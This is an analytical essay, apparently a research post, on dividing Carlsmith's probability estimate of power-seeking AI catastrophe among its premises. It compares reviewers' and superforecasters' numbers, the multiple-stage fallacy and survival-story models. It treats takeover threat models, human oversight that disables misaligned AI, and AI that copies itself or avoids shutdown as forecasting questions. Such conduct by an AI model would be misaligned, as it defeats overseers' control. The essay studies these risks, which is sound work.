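A premise's rank depends on its ratio to the reference point, whatever the scale. But that ratio depends on how much of the argument the premise covers, and Carlsmith could easily have divided the argument differently. For example, he could have combined his last three premises (High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe) into one. Given the first three premises, the combined premise would have a probability of 65% × 40% × 95% = 24.7%, and the product of all the premises' probabilities would still be 5.14%.

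### Merging the last three premises

Merging three premises into one does not change the forecast, so the merged premise should get the sum of the three old shares. Whether it does depends on the method used to divide the forecast.

| Method | Last three premises, separate | Last three, merged | Alignment difficulty before | Alignment difficulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, probability scale, from 100% | 46.8% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
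| Shapley, log-probability scale, from 100% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Shapley, probability scale, from 0% | 50% | 25% | 16.7% | 25% |
| First-failure division | 16.5% | 16.5% | 32.9% | 32.9% |

In the top row, the merged premise has a doubt of 75.3%, and the product of the other premises' probabilities just before the merged premise changes averages 54.8%. Multiplying the two gives 41.3 points, compared with 44.4 for the three separate premises combined. The difference of 3.2 points (before rounding) goes to the other premises, even though the doubts about them have not changed: 1.8 to Alignment difficulty, 0.9 to Timelines and 0.5 to Incentives.

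The loss comes from splitting overlaps equally, which is easiest to see if we treat the premises as if they were independent. In a future where Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment are false and the rest are true, the three false premises split that future's probability equally, so the last part of the argument gets two thirds of it. After the merger, only two premises are false in that future, and the last part gets half. The merger doesn't increase the last part's credit in any future. So when we start from 100%, merging uncertain premises always lowers their joint share and splitting one always raises it, as long as some other premise is also in doubt.

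Starting from 0% is much worse because all premises then get equal shares, so an author could make part of an argument look more important just by splitting it into more premises.

The log shares and the first-failure division both pass this test, since their amounts simply add up when neighbouring premises merge.

### No scale fixes the ranking

Passing the test doesn't stop the ranking from depending on how the argument is divided. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment tie for first place when there are six premises, but when there are four, the merged premise leads on every scale because its probability, 24.7%, is the lowest.

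Splitting a premise can also change the ranking. Carlsmith defends his 40% for Alignment difficulty by asking first how hard it is to build a system that won't seek power in unintended ways, and then how often a system that would do so still looks attractive to deploy. He gives no separate numbers for these two parts. If each became a premise at about 63%, so that the two multiply to 40%, Disempowerment alone would have the largest share, with 30.9% on the log scale and 28.6% on the probability scale. Each half of Alignment difficulty would get about half as much.

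Someone who wanted the start of the argument to get the largest share could split Disempowerment in the same way and merge Timelines with Incentives. The merged premise, that people will be able to build APS systems and will badly want to, has a probability of 52%, which is now the lowest. Even Catastrophe could get the largest share if the other five premises were split into 59, each with a probability a little above 95%. The argument would be very long but still valid.

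Even with six premises, the shares also depend on where the boundaries between them are drawn. High-impact failures requires a trillion dollars of damage, which is a round number. If Carlsmith had chosen a much larger one, High-impact failures would have been less likely, and Disempowerment would have been more likely once that much damage had happened. Suppose the two probabilities were 35% and 74% instead of 65% and 40%. Their product would still be 26%, but on the log scale, Disempowerment's share would fall from 30.9% to 10.0%, and the share for High-impact failures would rise from 14.5% to 35.4%, making it the largest.

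People argue about this boundary. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares doubts that many AI systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. He adds that a trillion isn't all that much these days and he would be happy to use ten trillion. Carlsmith replied that he was thinking of revising his number for Disempowerment to reflect a closer link between the two outcomes.

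### Carlsmith's own shorter version

In his appendix, Carlsmith recuts his argument into three premises, dropping Incentives and combining the last three premises into one, Takeover.

| Premise | Probability | Log share | Share on the probability scale | Log share of the same part in the six-premise version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 13.9% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Incentives | not included | none | none | 7.5% |
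| Alignment difficulty | 35% | 34.0% | 35.3% | 30.9% |
| Takeover | 20% | 52.1% | 48.3% | 47.1% |

The log shares change this time because Carlsmith estimated new numbers instead of just multiplying his old ones together. Some of the doubt about Incentives has moved into Alignment difficulty, now at 35%, and some seems to have moved into Takeover, at 20% instead of 24.7%. A premise can therefore keep the same name but include doubt that was previously counted under another premise.

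Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six premises are true, all three are true as well, so the three-premise product should be at least as high as the six-premise one, but it is 4.55% against 5.14%. Carlsmith would have needed at least 22.6% for Takeover to be consistent with his six numbers. The gap is well within the rounding, and he says he tried to keep the versions consistent. He also doubts that the exercise removed much bias, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

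### The multiple-stage fallacy

An author can divide an argument into different premises without changing the total estimate by calculating the new probabilities so that their product stays the same. If the author instead estimates each new premise afresh, the total may change, and critics of arguments like Carlsmith's say that longer lists of premises produce lower totals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In the passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the main mistake is multiplying absolute probabilities where the calculation needs conditional ones. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who had broken Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, when he should have used the view he would have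 held after seeing Trump survive all the earlier ones.

Soares turns this into a rule of thumb. People who want to look reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, so an argument with n steps tends towards a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and worries that the format produced most of the answer.

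He thinks the later probabilities should usually be much more extreme. If the first couple of steps on a list written in advance have happened, the steps probably have some common cause, and whoever wrote the list probably understood something about how events would unfold. The remaining steps should then look likely. A forecaster who got this right could add further steps without lowering the total probability, since each new one would be close to certain.

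Soares then compared his own estimates under the two versions. His numbers for the three-premise version gave 77%. His off-the-cuff numbers for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Since he was certain of both Incentives and Catastrophe, the two versions amount to the same claim, and the whole gap of about eight points comes from the format. He gave Alignment difficulty 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one, although it is the same premise for someone certain of Incentives. His log share for Timelines fell from 61% to 44%, although he gave the premise 85% both times.

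This test is small, but it is a reason for caution about reading much into shares. In one document, the same person gave two sets of shares for the same argument, and they differ by 17 points for the premise he doubted most. The choice of scale did not cause this difference, and changing the scale could not remove it.

Carlsmith accepts that the number of premises can bias the total, but he points out that a short argument can hide conjunctions, and that some conclusions do need many things to be true. His example, in his replies to Soares, is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who estimated that as a single premise, to avoid the fallacy, would probably give far too high a probability. He says the skill lies in cutting an argument "at the joints", so that the premises show all the conjunction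 the argument contains and no more. He considers three premises pretty minimal for the AI risk argument, because AI could arrive without alignment being hard, and alignment could be hard without everyone dying.

When several premises depend on a common factor, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise of its own. His candidates include a very fast takeoff and general civilisational incompetence. This seems to be good advice for estimating the total, but it would change the shares again. If incompetence is what makes both High-impact failures and Disempowerment likely, then once it is a separate premise, the probabilities of the other two rise towards 100% and much of their share moves to the new premise. Carlsmith also notes that some catastrophes would happen even in a competent world. The argument then has more than one route to its conclusion, and the formulas for a plain product no longer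 apply.

### When survival is the conjunction

Carlsmith also wrote "positive" versions of the argument, about humanity being fine, in case people find it virtuous to give a low probability to whatever claim they are considering. These don't answer Soares's objection, as he points out. Each positive premise gets 100% minus the original premise's probability, and humanity is safe if any one of the positive premises holds. Six premises at 50% therefore give a 63 in 64 probability of survival, so the bias toward a low estimate of risk remains.

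Soares wants an account in which survival requires several things to go right. He offers one with illustrative numbers that he says aren't his own. In it, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture approaches alignment seriously and competently.

| Safeguard | Probability | Share of the fall from certain survival, in points | Share, probability scale | Log share |
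|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 50% | 35.4 | 45.7% | 46.5% |
| Alignment is easy | 75% | 15.4 | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| Competent research culture | 60% | 26.7 | 34.4% | 34.2% |
| All three | 22.5% | 77.5 | 100% | 100% |

The mathematics is the same as before, except that the product is now the probability of survival and the reference point is a world where every safeguard is certain to hold.

A large share means opposite things in the two formats, however. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment have the largest shares of Carlsmith's estimate because they are the steps at which catastrophe is least likely to go ahead, so they are where humanity is best protected. In Soares's example, the largest share goes to the least reliable safeguard. If a forecaster reported a large share for alignment, it would mean that alignment will probably go well in Carlsmith's format but probably won't in Soares's.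 Readers therefore can't interpret a list of shares unless they know which event's probability the forecaster multiplied out.

The right format depends on what the world is like. The conjunctive view of survival looks strongest if many groups can build dangerous systems and one bad failure is enough to cause disaster, since then every group has to be careful. Ten developers who each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster have only a 60% chance of all avoiding it. How the list is cut matters here too. If the developers are listed as ten separate safeguards, none stands out as the weak point, but if they are combined into a single safeguard at 60%, they look weaker than the alignment problem does in the table.

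Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three safeguards. It might survive even if AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that is not very competent might still solve an easy problem. The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of survival, just as his own 5% is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving with at least one safeguard missing, its overall chance of survival would be 38%.

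That leaves both formats biased towards the outcome that the author didn't break into steps. Soares advises writing a conjunctive account of each outcome and trying to reconcile them, which is more work than either calculation but probably more useful.

### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), a more recent attempt, starts from survival but still expresses the probability of catastrophe as a product. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four stories in which humanity survives.

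- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that have such goals.

They picture the stories as slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a layer of safety and destruction happens only if every layer fails. The probability of destruction is the probability that technical plateau fails, times the probability that cultural plateau fails given that technical plateau has failed, and so on. Like Carlsmith's estimate, this is a product of premise probabilities, with each premise of the form "this layer fails".

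Several invented characters with different views illustrate how the method works. The table adds log shares for two of them, measured from a starting point where every layer is certain to fail.

| Survival story | "Alignment fan": chance of success | Log share | "Cultural plateau fan": chance of success | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 6.9% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 14.6% | 30% | 48.4% |
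| Alignment | 50% | 45.2% | 20% | 30.3% |
| Oversight | 40% | 33.3% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Probability of destruction | 21.6% | | 47.9% | |

Each chance assumes that the layers above it have failed. As in Carlsmith's argument, the largest share goes to the protection the forecaster trusts most. Merging the four stories back into the original two premises changes the alignment fan's shares to 21% for the claim that AI becomes extremely powerful and 79% for the claim that it then destroys humanity.

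These layers don't match Carlsmith's premises. If a frightening accident led to a lasting worldwide ban, Cappelen and colleagues would call this a cultural plateau and count it against the claim that AI becomes extremely powerful. Carlsmith also thinks accidents could lead to bans, but he treats this as a reason to doubt High-impact failures or Disempowerment, near the end of his list. Two people could therefore agree on how likely such a ban is but count it against premises in opposite halves of their arguments.

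In their responses to critics, the authors call the four stories conceptual engineering, meaning a way of dividing up possible futures that they find useful. They don't claim that it follows natural divisions, and they expect others to refine it. They are happy to add a fifth story based on Leonard Dung's point that humanity might survive because many superhuman systems hold each other in check, even if humans control none of them.

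Dung sees the omission as a sign of a wider problem. A forecaster who overlooks a way to survive will overestimate the risk, so survival stories give an upper bound, while arguments like Carlsmith's overlook ways to be destroyed and give a lower bound. He thinks adding a catch-all story for everything else doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He recommends using both methods. If the lower bound came out above the upper bound, at least one estimate would be wrong.

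Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but think the overestimate is small. They compare the estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could have some other reason, but it would be fairly odd. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because the list of usual reasons comes from seeing many friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI.

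Soares's worry about format also applies here, but in the opposite direction. A long enough list of ways to survive, each given a moderate chance, can make almost any danger look unlikely. If the alignment fan gives the new story a 10% chance, the probability of destruction drops from 21.6% to 19.4%. If he gives it a noncommittal 50%, the probability halves to 10.8%, and the new story ties with alignment for the largest share.

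The bounds can still give a range for the risk. Carlsmith considers only the period to 2070, but his lower bound also holds for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The range is only rough, since their definitions of the disaster differ somewhat. With Carlsmith's old numbers and the alignment fan's, the risk would be between 5% and 22%. The shares can't be combined in a similar way, because the two lists divide different doubts among different premises.

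Kate Vredenburgh questions whether one good layer is enough. She distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden attack by a powerful system, from accumulative ones, which build up like the weaknesses behind a financial crisis. In the accumulative case, AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military, and the connected systems become more fragile until some shock brings them down. A technical plateau wouldn't rule this out, because accumulative risks don't require extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI could cause extinction over hundreds of years, it wouldn't have reached a technical plateau on their definition. This answer keeps the model intact but makes a technical plateau harder to reach, so a forecaster who accepts it should lower the 10% or 5% in the table. If Vredenburgh is right that humanity needs several layers to hold at once, survival becomes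 the conjunction again, and the largest share moves from the layer a forecaster trusts most to the one he trusts least.

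## Can shares explain why forecasters disagree?

An earlier section used Soares's numbers to divide his disagreement with Carlsmith among three premises. The largest set of numbers for all six premises comes from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.21%, about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's 5.14%.

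### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, first answered the questions individually in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and some other superforecasters joined. The table uses the medians of everyone's last forecasts, from May 2023, and divides the drop from Carlsmith's product to the product of these medians among the premises.

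| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Shapley value, in points | Share, probability scale | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.23 | +0.49 | −9.9% | −6.5% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | +0.27 | −5.6% | −3.7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.45 | +0.90 | −18.3% | −11.6% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 0.38 | −1.80 | +36.6% | +29.8% |
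| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 | −3.13 | +63.5% | +64.9% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | −1.66 | +33.7% | +27.0% |
| All six | 5.14% | 0.21% | 0.04 | −4.93 | 100% | 100% |

The first three shares are negative because the superforecasters give those premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith does. The last three premises lower the product by 6.60 points and the first three raise it by 1.67, so the positive shares add up to 134% of the net difference.

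The superforecasters' optimism comes entirely from the second half of the argument. They give the first three premises together a probability of 41.8%, twice Carlsmith's 20.8%, but they give the last three, assuming the first three, only 0.5%, against his 24.7%. The running products are still fairly close after High-impact failures, at 10.4% for them and 13.5% for him. Both put the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 at roughly one in ten, and they mostly disagree about what would happen after that.

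Agreeing about disempowerment could close more or less of the gap than the premise's 64% share, depending on who changes their estimate. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' 5%, his product would fall to 0.64%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the superforecasters adopted his 40%, their product would rise to only 1.67%, which closes 30%. The Shapley value averages these two cases with the ones in between. If the gap is measured in halvings, either change removes three of the 4.6.

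In his response to the review, Carlsmith says he has updated somewhat towards the superforecasters but not heavily, because the written arguments he had read hadn't moved him much and the forecasters' record on such long-term questions is less proven. He is least inclined to defer to them on Catastrophe, which he considers substantially a matter of ethics. On his view, about a third of the gap on the probability scale, and a bit over a quarter on the log scale, is largely a disagreement about values, which a good forecasting record does little to settle.

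### Residuals that belong to no premise

The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability that all six premises are true. Their median was 1%, nearly five times the product of their premise medians. This direct estimate is about a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate, while the product is about a twenty-fifth of it.

No change to a single premise accounts for the difference between 0.21% and 1%, so that difference is a residual. On the log scale, the six premises account for 196% of the fall from Carlsmith's 5.14% to the superforecasters' 1%, and the residual accounts for minus 96%. Disempowerment alone would then have a share of 127%.

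One problem is that multiplying the median answers for each premise may not give the median of the forecasters' overall estimates. Suppose three forecasters give two premises 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%, but the median for each premise is 50%, and these multiply to 25%. Geometric means, which average the logarithms, avoid this problem, but a single answer of 0% makes them useless because it reduces the mean to 0% whatever the other answers are.

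In September 2022, the superforecasters' premise medians multiplied to 0.89%, but the median of their totals was 0.3%. By May 2023, the product had fallen to 0.21% and the median total had risen to 1%, so the product had moved away from Carlsmith's estimate while the median total had moved towards it. The additional forecasters may explain some of this. But dividing up the premise medians can't explain why the group became more worried, because the product of those medians fell.

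Some forecasters gave totals far from the product of their six numbers. One superforecaster gave numbers that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, with a total of 5%, and a third wrote "20% or around 0%". They may have included catastrophes that the six premises don't cover, read a premise differently from Carlsmith, or not multiplied their numbers.

Experts' estimates can leave residuals too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress and was one of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, gave premise probabilities that multiply to 43.5%, but his overall estimate was 65%. His review raised the multiple-stage fallacy, so he presumably trusted the overall estimate more. The residual is 21 of the 60 percentage points between him and Carlsmith, or 36%. On the log scale it is only 16%, because 65% is only about 1.5 times 43.5%.

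A forecaster may also have doubts that aren't about any particular premise. People often say that they can find no specific flaw in an argument like Carlsmith's, but that abstract arguments with many steps tend to be wrong. A forecaster who wants to halve the total for this reason can halve Disempowerment, which adds one halving to that premise's share, or multiply all six premises by 0.89, which adds a sixth of a halving to each share. The total is the same either way, so it can't show which he did. The low number for Disempowerment in the superforecasters' medians may therefore include some of this general scepticism.

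### The spread among the reviewers

Before the superforecasters, Open Philanthropy had asked a number of philosophers, AI researchers and others for reviews. Twelve are public, and nine of those reviewers gave a number for every premise. (Soares isn't one of them, because his numbers were for the three-premise version.)

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
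|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
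| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

We can divide the variance of the reviewers' estimates, which is their average squared distance from the mean. This is simpler than dividing the difference between every pair of reviewers, which would give 36 separate sets of shares.

On the log scale this is easy. Let Xᵢ be the logarithm of a reviewer's number for premise i, and T the logarithm of the product, so that T is the sum of the six Xᵢ. Begin with all the reviewers giving the same number for every premise, so that their products don't differ, and then restore their real numbers one premise at a time. Restoring premise i adds the variance of Xᵢ, plus twice its covariance with each premise restored earlier. The covariance is positive if reviewers with a high number for one premise tend to have a high number for the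 other. Each of the other premises comes earlier in half of the orders, so averaging turns "twice" into "once":

φᵢ = Var(Xᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(Xᵢ, T)

A premise's share of the variance is therefore its covariance with the total, divided by the variance of the total.

| Premise | Share, eight reviewers without Thorstad | Part from its own variance | Part from covariance with other premises | Share with Thorstad included |
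|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20.4% | 7.1% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Incentives | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.4% | 9.2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 24.7% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| High-impact failures | 17.2% | 17.4% | −0.2% | 6.2% |
| Disempowerment | 25.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 36.3% |
| Catastrophe | 10.9% | 1.7% | 9.2% | 0.1% |

No single premise stands out as the source of disagreement among the first eight reviewers. Disempowerment and Alignment difficulty each account for about a quarter of the disagreement, followed by Timelines and High-impact failures. Answers for Incentives range from 50% to 90%, but it accounts for very little of the disagreement because reviewers who gave it a higher probability don't consistently have higher overall risk estimates.

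About half of the variance comes from covariance between premises, because reviewers who give one premise a high probability tend to give others high probabilities too. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's numbers are all at or above Carlsmith's, and Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's are all at or below. The effect is clearest for Catastrophe. Reviewers mostly agree that it is likely, and its own variance is tiny, but it still gets a 10.9% share because the reviewers with the lowest numbers for it also tend to have low numbers for other premises.

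One explanation is that reviewers hold views that affect several premises at once. Kokotajlo thinks a lot of optimism depends on "warning shots", smaller accidents that would alarm people in time. A reviewer who expects good warning shots might give a lower probability to High-impact failures, Disempowerment or both. Aschenbrenner expects correction to be relatively easy unless AI improves explosively or many systems deceive people together for a long time, and this view could also affect more than one of his estimates. The Shapley value splits the covariance between two premises equally by convention, so the split doesn't show which premise the reviewers were thinking of.

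With so few reviewers, the shares also depend on who is included. Without Garfinkel, the share of Alignment difficulty falls from 25% to 12%. Without Aschenbrenner, Disempowerment falls from 25% to 18% and Alignment difficulty rises to 29%. Without the anonymous engineer, High-impact failures falls from 17% to 11%.

When Thorstad is included, his 0.1% for Alignment difficulty and 0.5% for Disempowerment bring those two premises' combined share of the variance to 84%. He is so far from the others that he contributes 77% of the total squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation rises from 2.3 halvings to 6.0. In percentage points it falls slightly, from 14.8 to 14.5, because Thorstad's product, 0.00002%, is less than half a point below Garfinkel's. Someone who cares about the risk in percentage points would therefore focus much more on Kokotajlo and Lifland than on Thorstad.

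We can do the same calculation for 19 of the 21 superforecasters' first answers. (Of the other two, one put Disempowerment at 0%, which has no logarithm, and the other didn't answer every question.) High-impact failures accounts for 45% of the variance, Disempowerment for 33% and Catastrophe for 21%, which leaves about 1% for the first three premises together. Without one forecaster's answer of 0.001% for High-impact failures, that premise's share falls to 21%, but the last three premises still account for 94%.

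The second half of the argument therefore explains almost all the spread among the superforecasters, and more than all of the gap between their medians and Carlsmith's. It explains only 53% of the spread among the eight reviewers, because they also disagree a lot about Timelines and Alignment difficulty. Naming one premise as the source of disagreement about AI risk would be misleading without saying whose disagreement it explains.

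### Models that combine the forecasters

Two other projects have used such numbers to show how uncertain the estimate is. In one, modellers put Carlsmith's argument into Analytica, a program for building probabilistic models. Users can enter their own six numbers, choose which reviewers to compare, and see the resulting probability of catastrophe. The model can also fit a curve to the reviewers' answers for each premise and combine the curves into a distribution for the total. On that distribution, half of experts would put the risk below 1% and a tenth would put it above 15%.

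The Analytica model treats general scepticism separately, which a plain product of the premises' probabilities can't do. Users can enter broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, and weight them against Carlsmith's argument. A forecaster who doesn't dispute any particular premise can therefore express his doubt without lowering his probability for Disempowerment.

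The other project is *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them about out-of-control AI given that artificial general intelligence has been invented, so the survey left out the Timelines premise and had no 2070 deadline. It also added a premise that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

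The average answers multiply to 18.7%, but the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the experts, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. These residuals have the same sign as Kokotajlo's and the superforecasters' in May 2023. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this pattern, but so would people including scenarios outside the list in their direct estimates.

Different views about Disempowerment account for most of the gap between the full group's estimate of 18.7% and the experts' 29.6%, but not for "almost all" of it, as Bates writes they appear to. The experts put this premise at 75.9% and the full group put it at 57.0%, by far the biggest difference in the survey, and its log share of the gap is 62%. The added premise about deliberate orders accounts for another 23%, since the experts gave it 69.3% and the full group 62.5%.

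The main part of the essay applies a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to study why we see no alien civilisations. Bates created 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the answers together. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't offset it because a probability can't exceed 100%. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the artificial forecasts, calculated on the odds.

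Several readers objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for someone who has to bet. Suppose you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The right probability to use for the bet is 25%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. The ordinary average of Bates's artificial forecasts is about 9.7%, six times the headline estimate. Bates replied that neither average matters as much as the full distribution.

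When the Analytica modellers made Carlsmith's six probabilities increasingly uncertain, the median of the product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. If they had broken survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps, more uncertainty would have made catastrophe look more likely. They call the apparent fall in risk an illusion, which seems right, since being less sure about the premises shouldn't by itself make the world safer.

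Both models also draw the premises independently, which matters because real forecasters' answers go together. Bates admits that the method is very sensitive to this. If we mix the answers of the eight reviewers in the same way, the geometric mean of the products stays at 4.7%, but the ordinary mean falls from 12.6% to 7.8%. Mixing rarely produces a forecaster like Kokotajlo, who is worried about every premise, and forecasters like him contribute most of the ordinary mean. The standard deviation also falls, from 2.3 halvings to 1.6. (The answers of Bates's 42 respondents may be less closely related than this.)

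A similar issue arises with the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that because of how the layers are related, even someone with no opinion about the individual layers should give destruction a higher probability than might first seem right.

### What would change the forecasters' minds

Dividing the gap between two forecasters' products among the premises shows where their numbers differ, but not why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned expert spent 31.

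The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that even these changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

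Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

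This suggests another reading of the superforecasters' 5% for Disempowerment. All of Carlsmith's premises have a deadline of 2070, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over in the 2200s has to give this premise a low probability, as does one who expects people to stay in control forever. A disagreement about timing can show up under Disempowerment even if both sides agree about Timelines. This is only a possibility, because the two projects asked different questions of different groups, but dividing the estimate by premise couldn't reveal it.

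The Institute also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change participants' minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected one of the top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 points.

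This 5% and the 64% for Disempowerment measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared directly. The 64% is a share of the gap between estimates that people have already given, and the six shares must add up to 100%. The 5% is a prediction of how much closer two people's estimates will be after they learn the answer to a question. The expected effects of several cruxes need not add up to the whole gap, and they probably overlap, since an AI that seeks power is also more likely to have other dangerous abilities.

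Another reason cruxes close so little of the gap is that, short of the disaster itself, nobody can observe by 2030 whether a trillion dollars of damage in 2060 would lead to human disempowerment. A question about AI abilities gives only indirect evidence. The Institute also points out that if a single early question could settle most of the dispute, people would probably already disagree less.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters assessed. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, had only 6.34% of the value that a perfect question would have. The questions resolving by 2030 were still about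 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

Both projects found that the two sides would learn most from different questions. Superforecasters and sceptics tended to care about concrete harm, or about AI visibly seeking power, while the concerned experts cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding. McCaslin and colleagues call their evidence weak because the samples were small, but it fits the superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters already think alignment is more likely to be hard than Carlsmith does, so further bad news about alignment would do little to bring the two sides together.

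The groups also disagreed about how to reason. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and they started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. A sceptic of this kind objects to multiplying premises at all, but when Good Judgment or Open Philanthropy asks for six probabilities, he has to express that objection by making one or more of them low.

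## Does any share say which premise drives the conclusion?

Saying that a premise "drives" an estimate can mean several things, and the answer can differ between meanings even when the six probabilities are the same. Lawyers face a similar problem when they split responsibility for an injury. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, considers the multiple meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another. For a product of premises, we can test four meanings by changing one premise's probability and holding the other five fixed.

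### Four meanings of "drives"

Carlsmith's estimate of 5.14% changes as follows.

| Premise | Probability | Estimate if it is certainly false | Estimate if its probability halves | Estimate if it gains ten points | Estimate if we take it for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 0% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 0% | 2.6% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
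| High-impact failures | 65% | 0% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 0% | 2.6% | impossible | 5.4% |

If "drives" means that the conclusion needs the premise, all six premises tie, which matches the equal Shapley shares that come from starting every premise at 0%. They also tie if "drives" means that a proportional change in the premise has a large effect, because halving any factor halves the product. Shapley shares match this second tie only when every premise has the same ratio to its starting value. For example, if a critic's six numbers were each 0.9 times Carlsmith's, each premise would account for one sixth of the gap between the two estimates, on any scale.

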